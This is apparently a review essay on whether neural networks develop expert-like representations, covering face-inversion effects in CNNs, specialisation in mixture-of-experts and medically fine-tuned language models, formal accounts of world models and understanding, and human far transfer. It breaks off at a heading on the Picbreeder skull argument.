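Two further experiments suggest that the inversion effect is not unique to faces. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse on upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. The effect seems to depend on what a network was trained on and in which orientation. These results are compatible with those of Kanwisher and colleagues, because training on fine distinctions can produce similar behaviour in any category even if the features learned are specific to that category.

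### Inversion effects without face training

Zhao and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer to sort images into faces and objects. When they turned the test images upside down, the networks' accuracy on faces fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy on objects did not fall, and in some networks it rose slightly. They argue that general object recognition can therefore produce human-like face processing.

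Two other studies suggest that it can't. In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) also retrained only the last layer, but their networks had to identify 30 individual people and 30 individual cups. Turning the images upside down reduced accuracy significantly more for faces than for cups in the two networks that had previously learned faces, but not in the two that had previously learned objects. Both pairs had the same two designs, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

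In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the network AlexNet on object images after removing every image they found that contained a human or other primate face, including cartoons and artwork. Two of the network's channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across the image) still responded more to faces than to any other category. These channels responded about equally to upright and inverted faces. In an ordinary AlexNet, whose training images included some faces, the two most face-selective channels responded more to upright faces.

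| Study | Previous training | What the researchers measured | Inversion effect for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Objects | Sorting faces from objects | Yes, in all five networks |
| Tian and colleagues | Objects | Identifying individual faces and cups | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Faces | Identifying individual faces and cups | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Objects, with some faces | Response of two channels | Yes |
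| Xu and colleagues | Objects, without faces | Response of two channels | No |

Zhao's and Tian's results probably differ mainly because Zhao's networks had to detect faces, while Tian's had to identify them. The amount of retraining can't explain the difference, because both teams retrained only the last layer. In Zhao's task, "object" covered everything that wasn't a face. An upside-down chair still looks nothing like a face, so it remains easy to classify, but an upside-down face differs from the mostly upright faces the network has learned to detect. In this task, inversion could therefore lower performance more for faces than for objects, even if the network had no special way of processing faces.

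The two tasks also had different answer choices. Tian's object-trained AlexNet still classified 99.7% of upside-down faces as some person's face, perhaps because the only other choices were cups. Zhao and colleagues trained the five networks to identify 1,000 people, but report only overall accuracy for that task, not a comparison of upright and inverted faces. That comparison would have tested more directly whether object training can produce the inversion effect found in studies of recognising individuals.

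Whether a network shows an inversion effect also depends on what is measured. Tian's and Xu's teams both used the standard AlexNet from PyTorch, a software library. The network showed the effect when Xu's team measured the response of selected channels, but not when Tian's team measured how accurately it identified people. Tian and colleagues mention another study in which face-selective units in an AlexNet with random weights responded more to upright faces. A stronger response to upright faces is therefore not good evidence that a network has learned to recognise them. Likewise, the lack of such a response in the face-deprived network doesn't show how well it could identify people upside down.

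Xu and colleagues could have tested this directly. They had trained a classifier to identify 133 people from the face-deprived network's activations, and it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary network. Object training had produced features that could distinguish individual faces, but the researchers measured the effect of inversion only through channel responses to 20 faces.

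Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection to the work of Dobs's team and others, arguing that activations in a network that has never learned a task involving faces may not reflect face processing. This is a reasonable criticism of tests that use object networks without retraining, but it does not apply to Tian's study, where the networks had learned to identify faces before the test.

Accidental exposure to faces is a less likely explanation for the conflict. Zhao and colleagues regard their ImageNet networks as having no experience of human faces because the faces in that collection are blurred. The maintainers announced the blurring only in 2021, so networks trained on earlier copies would have seen some unblurred faces. But Zhao's team repeated the experiment with networks trained on a different collection, from which they had removed images of people, and four of the five designs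 still showed the effect. In one design, removing images of animals as well made the effect 8.7 points smaller, so experience with animal faces may sometimes contribute.

Training on objects seems to be enough for a network to detect faces and, with a retrained last layer, to identify some people. The evidence that training on objects also makes upside-down faces disproportionately hard to identify is much weaker. This effect appears more consistently when training on individual faces has changed the network's earlier layers.

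A network that recognizes upside-down faces less well than upright ones, as people do, may still make different mistakes from a person. In a study by Tian and colleagues, the face-trained network VGG-Face classified 83% of upside-down faces as cups. In one of its later layers, the average correlation between its activations for upside-down faces and cups was 0.66, compared with about zero for upside-down and upright faces. Tian and colleagues interpret this as support for a theory that people process upside-down faces as objects. But people who struggle to name an upside-down face can usually still tell that it is a face, so much of this network's inversion effect comes from an error that people rarely make.

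### How people tell faces apart

Diamond and Carey thought that experts rely on the distances between features. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested two networks trained to identify faces. Changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, altered the networks' representations more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's.

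This doesn't show that the same information causes the inversion effect. Yovel and colleagues point out that people also show the effect for faces that differ only in their parts, and can recognise faces with distorted proportions. The birds in their photographs had no clear arrangement of parts like a face's, yet the inversion effect was about as large for individual birds as for faces.

A network can also share some human tendencies but not others. People often see faces in objects such as clouds or car fronts, a tendency called pareidolia. Zhao's object-trained networks classified 13% to 20% of such images as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Gupta and Dobs (2025) found in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks optimized for face and object recognition* that training on both faces and objects produced human-like pareidolia. The characteristics in the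 2023 study by Dobs and colleagues, by contrast, appeared in networks trained only to identify faces.

High accuracy does not guarantee human-like judgements. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial networks that did better than typical people on standard face-matching tasks. But the networks also accepted as matches some altered pairs that people would have rejected.

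### How much experience a network needs

People can recognise someone from many angles, and they rely on some facial features more than others. *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features, and identity face classification* (Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much experience a network needs to do the same by training VGG-16 on 64 sets of faces. The sets contained between 2 and 1,000 people, with between 1 and 300 photographs of each.

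Networks trained on fewer than 10 people never exceeded 75% accuracy (chance was 50%) at deciding whether two new photographs showed the same person, even with 300 training photographs of each person. Networks trained on fewer than five photographs per person also stayed below 75%, even with 1,000 people. A network needs to see many people to learn how faces differ, and many photographs of each person to learn which differences between photographs to ignore.

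In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, photographs of two different people facing forward were more alike than photographs of the same person facing forward and turned to one side. A network trained on more than 8,000 people represented photographs of the same person as more alike, even when the angle changed. The network also became more sensitive to a set of features that people rely on to identify faces. Changing these features makes a face look like someone else's.

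All of these abilities developed together as the training sets grew larger and more varied. The researchers suggest that the abilities depend on similar features, since a feature that identifies someone from every angle is useful for all of them. But the researchers compared networks trained on different amounts of data, not the same network at different times, so the results don't show whether one ability develops first during training, as broad distinctions do in the plant and animal network. They also didn't test upside-down faces. Yovel and colleagues' conclusion that experience matters little may therefore hold only once a network has enough examples to recognise individuals well.

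### Competing training goals

Learning to identify people is only one possible reason for human-like face perception. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six versions of VGG-16 with different goals:

- Two learned to identify people, one from real photographs and one from computer-generated faces.
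- Two learned to compress an image and reconstruct it, again using either real or computer-generated faces.
- One learned to work out the shape, surface colouring, expression, angle and lighting that a computer had used to generate a face.
- One learned to recognise objects.

The researchers asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how similar the two faces in each pair looked, then compared their rankings with similarities in each network's activations. The six networks matched people's rankings about equally well on randomly chosen computer-generated faces, all seen from the front. The training goal could still matter, because if two networks both represent one pair as similar and another as different, the rankings can't show which network is more like people.

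Guo and colleagues therefore created faces on which the networks disagreed as much as possible. These faces revealed clear differences between the networks, but the best network depended on the type of image. Two networks did best on computer-generated faces seen from different angles: the one that inferred how a face had been generated and the one that learned to reconstruct real photographs. For realistic faces, the network trained to identify real people did best overall, followed by the object network.

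The kind of training images mattered too. On the frontal faces where the networks disagreed, networks trained on real photographs, with their natural variety, matched people's judgements better than networks trained for the same goal on computer-generated faces, even though the test faces were also computer-generated.

The object network's good results show that a network doesn't need to identify people to judge the similarity of faces somewhat as people do. These results don't contradict the studies that found an inversion effect only after face training, because judging how similar two upright faces look is a different task from recognising an upside-down face. On the frontal faces, even the best network matched people's rankings less well than people matched one another's, and the gap was wider for the faces on which the networks disagreed.

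## Language models: what specialised text changes

The networks trained on faces or birds each learned a narrow field. A general language model learns from text on many subjects, including medicine, law and programming, and developers sometimes train it further on text from one field. Researchers have studied whether different parts of such a model handle different subjects, and whether further training builds new representations or makes existing ones easier to use. Most of the evidence on further training comes from medicine.

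### "Experts" that are not specialists

Many current language models use a design called a mixture of experts. The "experts" are not specialists in the ordinary sense. Each one is a group of neurons, and "module" is a clearer name. In every layer, a small network called a router scores the modules for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses only the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 modules in each layer and uses eight per token. The layer's output is

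$$y=\sum_j g_j\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the output of module $j$ and $g_j$ is the router's weight for it, which is zero for unused modules. This lets a model store information in all its modules while paying the computing cost of only a few.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether modules specialise by subject. Some found that routers selected certain modules more often for code or scientific text, while others found that the selection depended mainly on the token itself. These studies counted how often the router selected each module, which doesn't show what the module contributed. Two studies from November 2026 measured the contributions.

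### Neurons for each subject

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured the importance of each neuron $i$ for a collection of text:

$$I_i=\lVert w_i\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t\big[g(t)\,a_i(t)\big]^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $g(t)$ is the router's weight for its module, and $w_i$ holds the weights through which the neuron affects the layer's output. The researchers used six models and nine collections of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They split each collection in half and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer. The two halves of a collection shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons on average, while different collections shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

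Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this gap. When the researchers counted only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every collection, it was still 74% to 91% as large. The same token therefore involves different neurons in different contexts. The format of the text also matters. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their neurons, so some "medical" neurons may be specific to medical exam questions.

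Removing the top 10% of neurons for code reduced all six models' scores to almost zero on two programming tests. Removing a random 10% lowered scores on any test by at most 16 points. The models need the top neurons to write code, but they may also need many of them for other tasks, because the researchers tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching subject.

The results for medicine were weaker. In five models, removing medical neurons lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions, by 5 to 38 points. In the sixth, accuracy rose from 15% to as much as 46%. That model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the removal only changed which answer it gave most often.

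Zhou and colleagues also examined copies of models saved during training. In the earliest copy of OLMoE, from 0.4% of the way through pretraining, the overlap was already 70.5% within subjects and 20.8% between them, close to the final 74.3% and 23.7%. The subjects stayed about equally separate even though the ranking of neurons by importance changed greatly, with a correlation of only 0.34 between the first and last copies. The researchers had no earlier copy, so they couldn't tell how much of the separation an untrained network would also show.

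### From programming to Java

In *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers looked for finer divisions by training sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each autoencoder had about a million features. A layer's output is a sum over modules, so the activation of an active feature $i$ also splits exactly into a part from each module:

$$f_i=\sum_j g_j\,(w_i\cdot u_j)+b_i$$

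where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the autoencoder's weights and constant for that feature. In all three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one module that supplied at least a fifth of their activation on average.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 of the features that each module in one layer mainly controlled. Some modules had clear themes:

| Module | Theme | Share of its features on the theme | Share in other modules |
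|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Web pages and their behaviour in a browser | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Others were less tidy. Module 72 combined computer algorithms with exercise and health.

GPT-5.5 sorted the 128 modules into broad groups, placing 28 in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning. Another 21 dealt with the form of text, such as punctuation. Art appeared in only one label, alongside animals. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that a subject with more training data receives more modules and finer distinctions. This would resemble the simulated bird expert, which learned to separate bird species because it saw more examples of birds.

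The idea remains a conjecture because Qwen3's developers haven't published the proportions of its training data. Zhuo and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose data was about 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code. If Qwen3's mixture were similar, mathematics should have more modules than computing, but it has fewer. Zhuo and colleagues also studied only one model and did not test whether disabling the Java module made the model worse at Java programming.

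### Medical models and their starting points

Developers have made many medical models by training a general model further on medical text. The fairest test of this training compares each medical model with the model it came from. Jeong, Lipton and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, giving each three worked examples before a question. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. Their extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered ten language models. On questions about clinical notes, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%.

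Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six and found gains over their general counterparts on most of its datasets. One of these comparisons is unfair because only one of the two models had been trained to reason step by step. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Google's MedGemma 27B answered 84.7% of 3,076 medical questions correctly and beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. But specialised models came last in *LiveMedBench* (2026), behind both commercial and open general models. The models compared also differed in size and design, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

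A model can get better at predicting medical text without getting better at answering medical questions. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model with fewer than a billion weights whose perplexity on medical text roughly halved during further training. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave each correct token, so halving perplexity doubles the typical probability of the correct token. Over the same period, average accuracy on three question sets went from 29.9% to 30.0%. The model had learned how medical writing sounds but not the facts the questions required. A larger model might learn both, since this one started out barely better than guessing on some questions.

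### New knowledge or a new emphasis

Several studies compared the internal workings of medical and general models. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) recorded which neurons were active as models from three families processed medical papers. Medical training changed the pattern of active neurons very little.

They then subtracted the weight changes from each medical model, which restores its starting model. Average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72% to 25% for a Llama model, from 80% to 74% for a Qwen model and hardly at all for a Phi model. The restored Llama model gave answers in a valid format only 55% of the time and scored below chance on several four-choice tests, so much of what the weight changes had added was probably the ability to follow instructions. The Phi model's starting model could already do this.

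Tanwar and colleagues also conclude that medical training adds new knowledge mainly to the parts of each layer that contain the neurons, while its changes to attention mostly strengthen what is already there. They base this on the share of each weight change that lies along output directions the original weights already used. In the Llama model, that share was about 28% for two of the three neuron matrices and 75% to 97% for the attention matrices.

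The shapes of the matrices could explain most of this contrast. Each of those two neuron matrices turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so its existing directions can fill at most 4,096 / 14,336, or 29%, of the output space, and about the same share of a random change would lie along them. In the Qwen model, the equivalent figure is 3,584 / 18,944, or 19%, and the measured shares were 20% and 21%. The third neuron matrix maps the larger space back to the smaller one, so its existing directions can fill the whole output space, and its measured shares were 98% and 99%. The low shares are therefore poor evidence that the neurons stored new medical knowledge.

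Results from sparse autoencoders also suggest that much of the structure exists before medical training. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports features for clinical topics, such as medical imaging, in general Gemma 2 models. According to *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), an autoencoder trained on a general Gemma model reconstructed MedGemma's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.997 on both medical and general text. Even with such a high score, medical training could still have made small changes that matter for particular answers.

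Existing knowledge also seems to help a model learn new facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers taught a model the code numbers for terms in a catalogue of medical symptoms and signs. How quickly it learned each pair depended strongly on whether it already weakly associated the term with its number.

### More terms labelled as jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a general Llama model with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. In one task, the models chose the definition of a term from a patient's record. The general model was right 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other task, the models decided whether a term was jargon that an ordinary reader probably wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical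 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

UltraMedical correctly labelled about 13 percentage points more of the real jargon than the general model did, but it also mislabelled about 24 points more of the ordinary terms as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction".

Specialists originally marked all the terms in the dataset as hard for people with little schooling. Keng and Sun then used an automatic filter to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical meaning was close to an everyday one. Some of UltraMedical's supposed errors therefore match the specialists' original labels and may not be mistakes.

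To see what had changed, the researchers calculated how much each attention head and block of neurons contributed directly to the answer. Mostly the same parts were important in both models, but UltraMedical relied more on parts that favoured the answer "jargon". When the researchers adjusted the weight of each part, reducing two of them almost to zero, UltraMedical's score on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. This suggests that the change was in how much the model relied on each part, at least for direct contributions. The method can't detect changes in how one part affects another, and the study covered only one pair of models.

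Probes offer mixed evidence on whether medical training makes information easier to extract. *MedProb* (2026) tested two pairs of models that process both images and text, each with a medical model and a general one. In one pair, probes did slightly better on the medical model at most layers, but in the other, the general model had the highest score.

A model's answers can also improve or worsen without much change in what a probe can detect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six models before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Probes classified statements containing "not" as true or false almost perfectly, even in models whose answers were poor, and the later training improved the answers. The same kind of training made answers worse on average when the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, although probes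 still separated the texts well. Neither task involved professional knowledge, but a medical model could change in the same way.

### Ruling out other effects of training

Medical training also changes a model's style and answering habits, so a difference from the original model need not come from medical content. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes controls that address this problem, although its fields were kinds of thinking rather than professions. The researchers specialised three language models in sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. Some versions received only an instruction to focus on the field. Others received an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on the field's text while the original weights stayed fixed.

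The researchers used each version's activations to predict brain scans of people listening to or reading language. They ranked the versions by how well each predicted activity in the brain region associated with each field. If specialisation made no difference, the version specialised in the matching field would rank 3.5 out of six on average. It ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12.

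The controls covered several other explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained adapters with random weights | Any change of similar size would have the same effect |
| Six adapters trained on the same mixture of all six fields | The versions differ only because training varies from run to run |
| Adapters trained on text in styles such as pirate English | Any consistent change in the text would have the same effect |

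In 14 of the 18 combinations, the specialised versions matched their brain regions better than at least 95% of the possible pairings of mixed-data adapters with regions. The adapters for pirate English and other styles differed from one another nearly four times as much as the specialised ones did, but not in a way that matched the brain regions. The size of a change, random variation in training and a distinctive style are therefore unlikely to explain the overall result.

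Vocabulary may still contribute. In two of nine comparisons, a list of the field's words did at least as well as an instruction to focus on the field. The researchers had no similar control for the adapters, such as training on the same text with its words shuffled. Instructions change no weights but worked about as well as adapters overall, which suggests that the models already had the relevant representations. But predicting brain activity well doesn't make a model better at its field. A medical version of this experiment would need to test diagnoses and include a control model trained on an equal amount of unrelated text.

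### A diagnosis between the symptoms and the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that a general model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, internally used the concept of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, to answer a question that never named it. The question described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's first choice was disturbed vision, followed by protein in the urine, both of which are signs of pre-eclampsia.

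The researchers traced the answer using transcoders, which others have used on protein models. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which supported the two answers. Weaker features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits those disorders.

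The intervention changed the answer in a medically sensible way, which is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate diagnosis in this case. It doesn't show how often the model reasons like this. The researchers report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### High scores and altered questions

AI systems now outperform doctors on some simulated cases. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Language models used on their own may be weaker at asking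 for information. *LiveMedBench* found that even the best models often gave advice without first asking for missing details.

A high score on fixed questions may also depend on their wording or answer options. In 2025, Bedi and colleagues tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the original answer should choose the new option. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3. The first two were trained to reason step by step, and newer models may do better still. The change also made the task harder, because a model had to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment instead of finding the best one.

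In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages while keeping the medical facts the same. The models they tested became more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. The altered wording might have changed how the models represented the illness, or only how they turned that representation into advice. Comparing probes with answers, as Laubrock did, could help distinguish these explanations.

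## When a learned representation counts as expertise

A language model that does well on medical exam questions but worse when the wording changes is an expert by some standards and not by others. The main candidate standards are reliable performance, information that a probe can decode, information that the network uses, a compact model that carries over to new tasks, errors like those of specialists, and knowledge that others can learn. People disagree about what networks understand partly because they apply different standards.

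### Performance and errors

We usually judge human expertise by performance rather than by examining the brain. Patients, for example, choose a surgeon by results. Vafa's taxi study also judged networks mainly by their outputs, although it required the networks to be consistent over long routes.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that test scores are harder to interpret for networks than for people, because tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people solve them. In 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a child understands that others can hold false beliefs. Ullman then found that small changes to such stories made language models do much worse. A child who passes probably reasons about beliefs, but those early models may have learned patterns from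 published versions of the test.

Millière and Buckner argue that a network's mistakes don't always prove that it lacks an ability, just as linguists often blame a person's grammatical slips on limited memory or attention rather than ignorance of the rules. But explaining a network's mistakes this way requires independent evidence. There is some for Leela's forgotten chess puzzles, where the correct move ranks highest in the middle layers but not in the final output.

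Psychologists such as Dobs and colleagues look for weaknesses that networks share with people. Two systems that fail on the same unusual cases are more likely to work in similar ways than two that only agree on easy ones. But similar error rates can have different causes, as when VGG-Face misclassified upside-down faces as cups. This test also measures resemblance to human experts more than skill. A network that diagnosed melanoma without a dermatologist's typical mistakes would do worse on it despite being better at diagnosis.

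### Decoding, use and misrepresentation

The best argument for decodability as a test of representation is that later layers could easily use any fact that a simple probe can read from the activations. Millière and Buckner reply that if someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

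Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it, influence the network's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and can misrepresent it. Researchers use interventions to test for influence, but they rarely test for misrepresentation. An Othello network might, for example, encode a white disc where the real one is black, then predict moves that would be legal only on the encoded board. Such an error would be good evidence that the network relies on its encoding.

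### A formal definition of a world model

Li and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition. They split a network into two stages, $f_1$ and $f_2$. In Othello-GPT, $f_1$ turns a list of moves into activations, and $f_2$ turns the activations into predictions. Let $\alpha$ be the function that records a game $w$ as a list of moves, $\varphi_1$ the function that gives the game's current board, and $g$ a probe. The activations contain a world model if, for every game,

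$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi_1(w)$$

In other words, the probe recovers the same board that an observer of the game would see. Real networks satisfy this only approximately.

Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must be simple. Otherwise, any network that preserved the list of moves would qualify, because a complicated enough $g$ could replay the game itself. Three further conditions exclude other trivial cases:

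- **Learned.** No function as simple as $g$ can obtain the model directly from the input. A planet's velocity is roughly the difference between its last two positions, divided by the time between them. If a network receives coordinates, a linear probe could therefore find the velocity without the network having learned anything.
- **Emergent.** No similarly simple function can obtain the model from the output. This excludes a network that represents pneumonia only because its task is to report pneumonia. The Othello board passes, because different boards can allow the same moves.
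- **Causal.** The model determines at least some aspect of the output. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing the neuron at one value produced positive text, and fixing it at another produced negative text. The neuron controlled the tone but not the exact characters.

Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have local world models, which work only for some kinds of input. A network can also combine a world model with heuristics, as they believe Othello-GPT does. Their definition doesn't require a network to apply its model to a new task, so a network could meet it and still fail Vafa's transfer tests.

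### Understanding as compression

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a stricter standard, under which a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it. Stable rules must connect the model to the thing itself, such as the convention that each Othello token stands for a square. The system must also be able to derive roughly correct predictions from the model. A probe that researchers train afterwards can provide evidence of understanding, but it is not part of the system.

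To distinguish a real regularity from a memorised list, Freeborn compares the lengths of descriptions. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ if

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, $L(D\mid H)$ the number needed to fill in what it leaves out, and $L(D)$ the number needed to list the data.

Freeborn trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Listing the answers to the training pairs would take about 52,000 bits, whereas the rule fits in a line of code. The network soon answered these pairs almost perfectly but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. By then, its outputs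 had developed a regular structure that reflected the sum of the two numbers.

Freeborn's account of understanding requires compression, but also predictions that stay stable when irrelevant details change, because shortcuts compress data too. For example, "X-rays from Mount Sinai show pneumonia" is a short rule that beats chance on the pooled images. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and both Othello-GPT and the addition network have some.

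### Where networks fall short of science

The ideal of scientific understanding is stricter. It requires a theory to derive a phenomenon from something more fundamental, explain many cases with a few principles, and use symbols that others can inspect, criticise and improve. The last requirement is the best argument for counting knowledge as expertise only if it can be passed on, as AlphaZero's concepts were to grandmasters.

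Freeborn argues that networks usually have a "fractured understanding" instead. They combine many local rules, mix factors that should be separate, and depend on cues that may hold only in the training data. Their internal variables often don't match the subject's natural variables. Ordinary training permits this because patchwork solutions are plentiful and easy to find, and once the error is low, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise them.

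The form of the task can matter as much as the training. Freeborn fitted two systems to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned curves of the planet's position in the sky against the date, which captured its regular motion but not an orbit. The other fitted the parameters of an elliptical orbit and estimated its eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. It could do this largely because Freeborn had built the ellipse into the system.

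One of Freeborn's examples of mismatched variables is less convincing, because researchers, not Othello-GPT, started with variables that didn't suit the rules.

Someone who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and a chess grandmaster can't fully explain a judgement about a position. If expertise required people to put all their knowledge into words, many human experts would not qualify.

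### How far human skill transfers

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives geometry and calculus as an example of near transfer, and chess and mathematics as an example of far transfer.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. To find out whether training causes such differences, Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined experiments on children and young adolescents. The table shows how much more the trained groups improved than the control groups, in standard deviations:

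| Training | All studies | Control group did nothing special | Control group did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not reported | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefits almost disappeared when the control group also had something new to do, which suggests that excitement and expectations produced most of them. Near transfer was much stronger. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with children who did another activity.

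*Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) describes transfer as limited to the trained skill and, at best, similar ones. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive training and sport. Exceptions include a study cited in *Psychological perspectives on expertise*, in which computerised training helped with a bookkeeping task.

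Sala and Gobet attribute the general pattern to the way experts store knowledge. A chess master knows tens of thousands of chunks, which are useful only in chess. But the training experiments tested children rather than masters, so they provide only indirect evidence about what experts can transfer.

### What remains of the objection

Far transfer can't be a requirement for expertise if human experts rarely show it. Relying on stored patterns doesn't disqualify a network either, since chess masters rely on them too. But many of the tests that networks failed stayed within one field. One test added detours without changing the street map, and KataGo lost games involving rings of stones that even amateurs can judge.

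Human experts also struggle with unusual cases in their own fields. Chess masters lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed randomly, and misleading surface features reduce physicists' accuracy. A fair test therefore needs cases that specialists in the field can handle.

The orbit network is harder to judge by this standard. Kepler predicted orbits without knowing the law of gravity, and Freeborn credits him with real understanding, though less than Newton's. The network failed to predict forces, which puts it below Newton but not necessarily below Kepler. Still, it had force values from thousands of simulated systems to learn from, though a physicist would normally also be told what the numbers meant.

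### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can perform perfectly even when its internal representations are disordered. The paper studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can draw a similar picture for each neuron.

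One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose their favourites from a set of 15 pictures. An evolutionary program varied the networks behind the chosen pictures, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train a network with random starting weights to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

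The two networks produced the same image of a skull, but their neurons represented it differently. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the output, and changing weights distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores the same regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because parts that should vary independently affect one another. They argue that such representations make it harder for a network to learn, generalise and create.

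Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 counted both correctly, which they say could reflect either better organisation or just more examples. But if identical outputs can come from different internal mechanisms, inconsistent outputs can't settle how a model works internally either. GPT-3 might have had one method of adding and sometimes misread the list.

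### Replies to the skull argument

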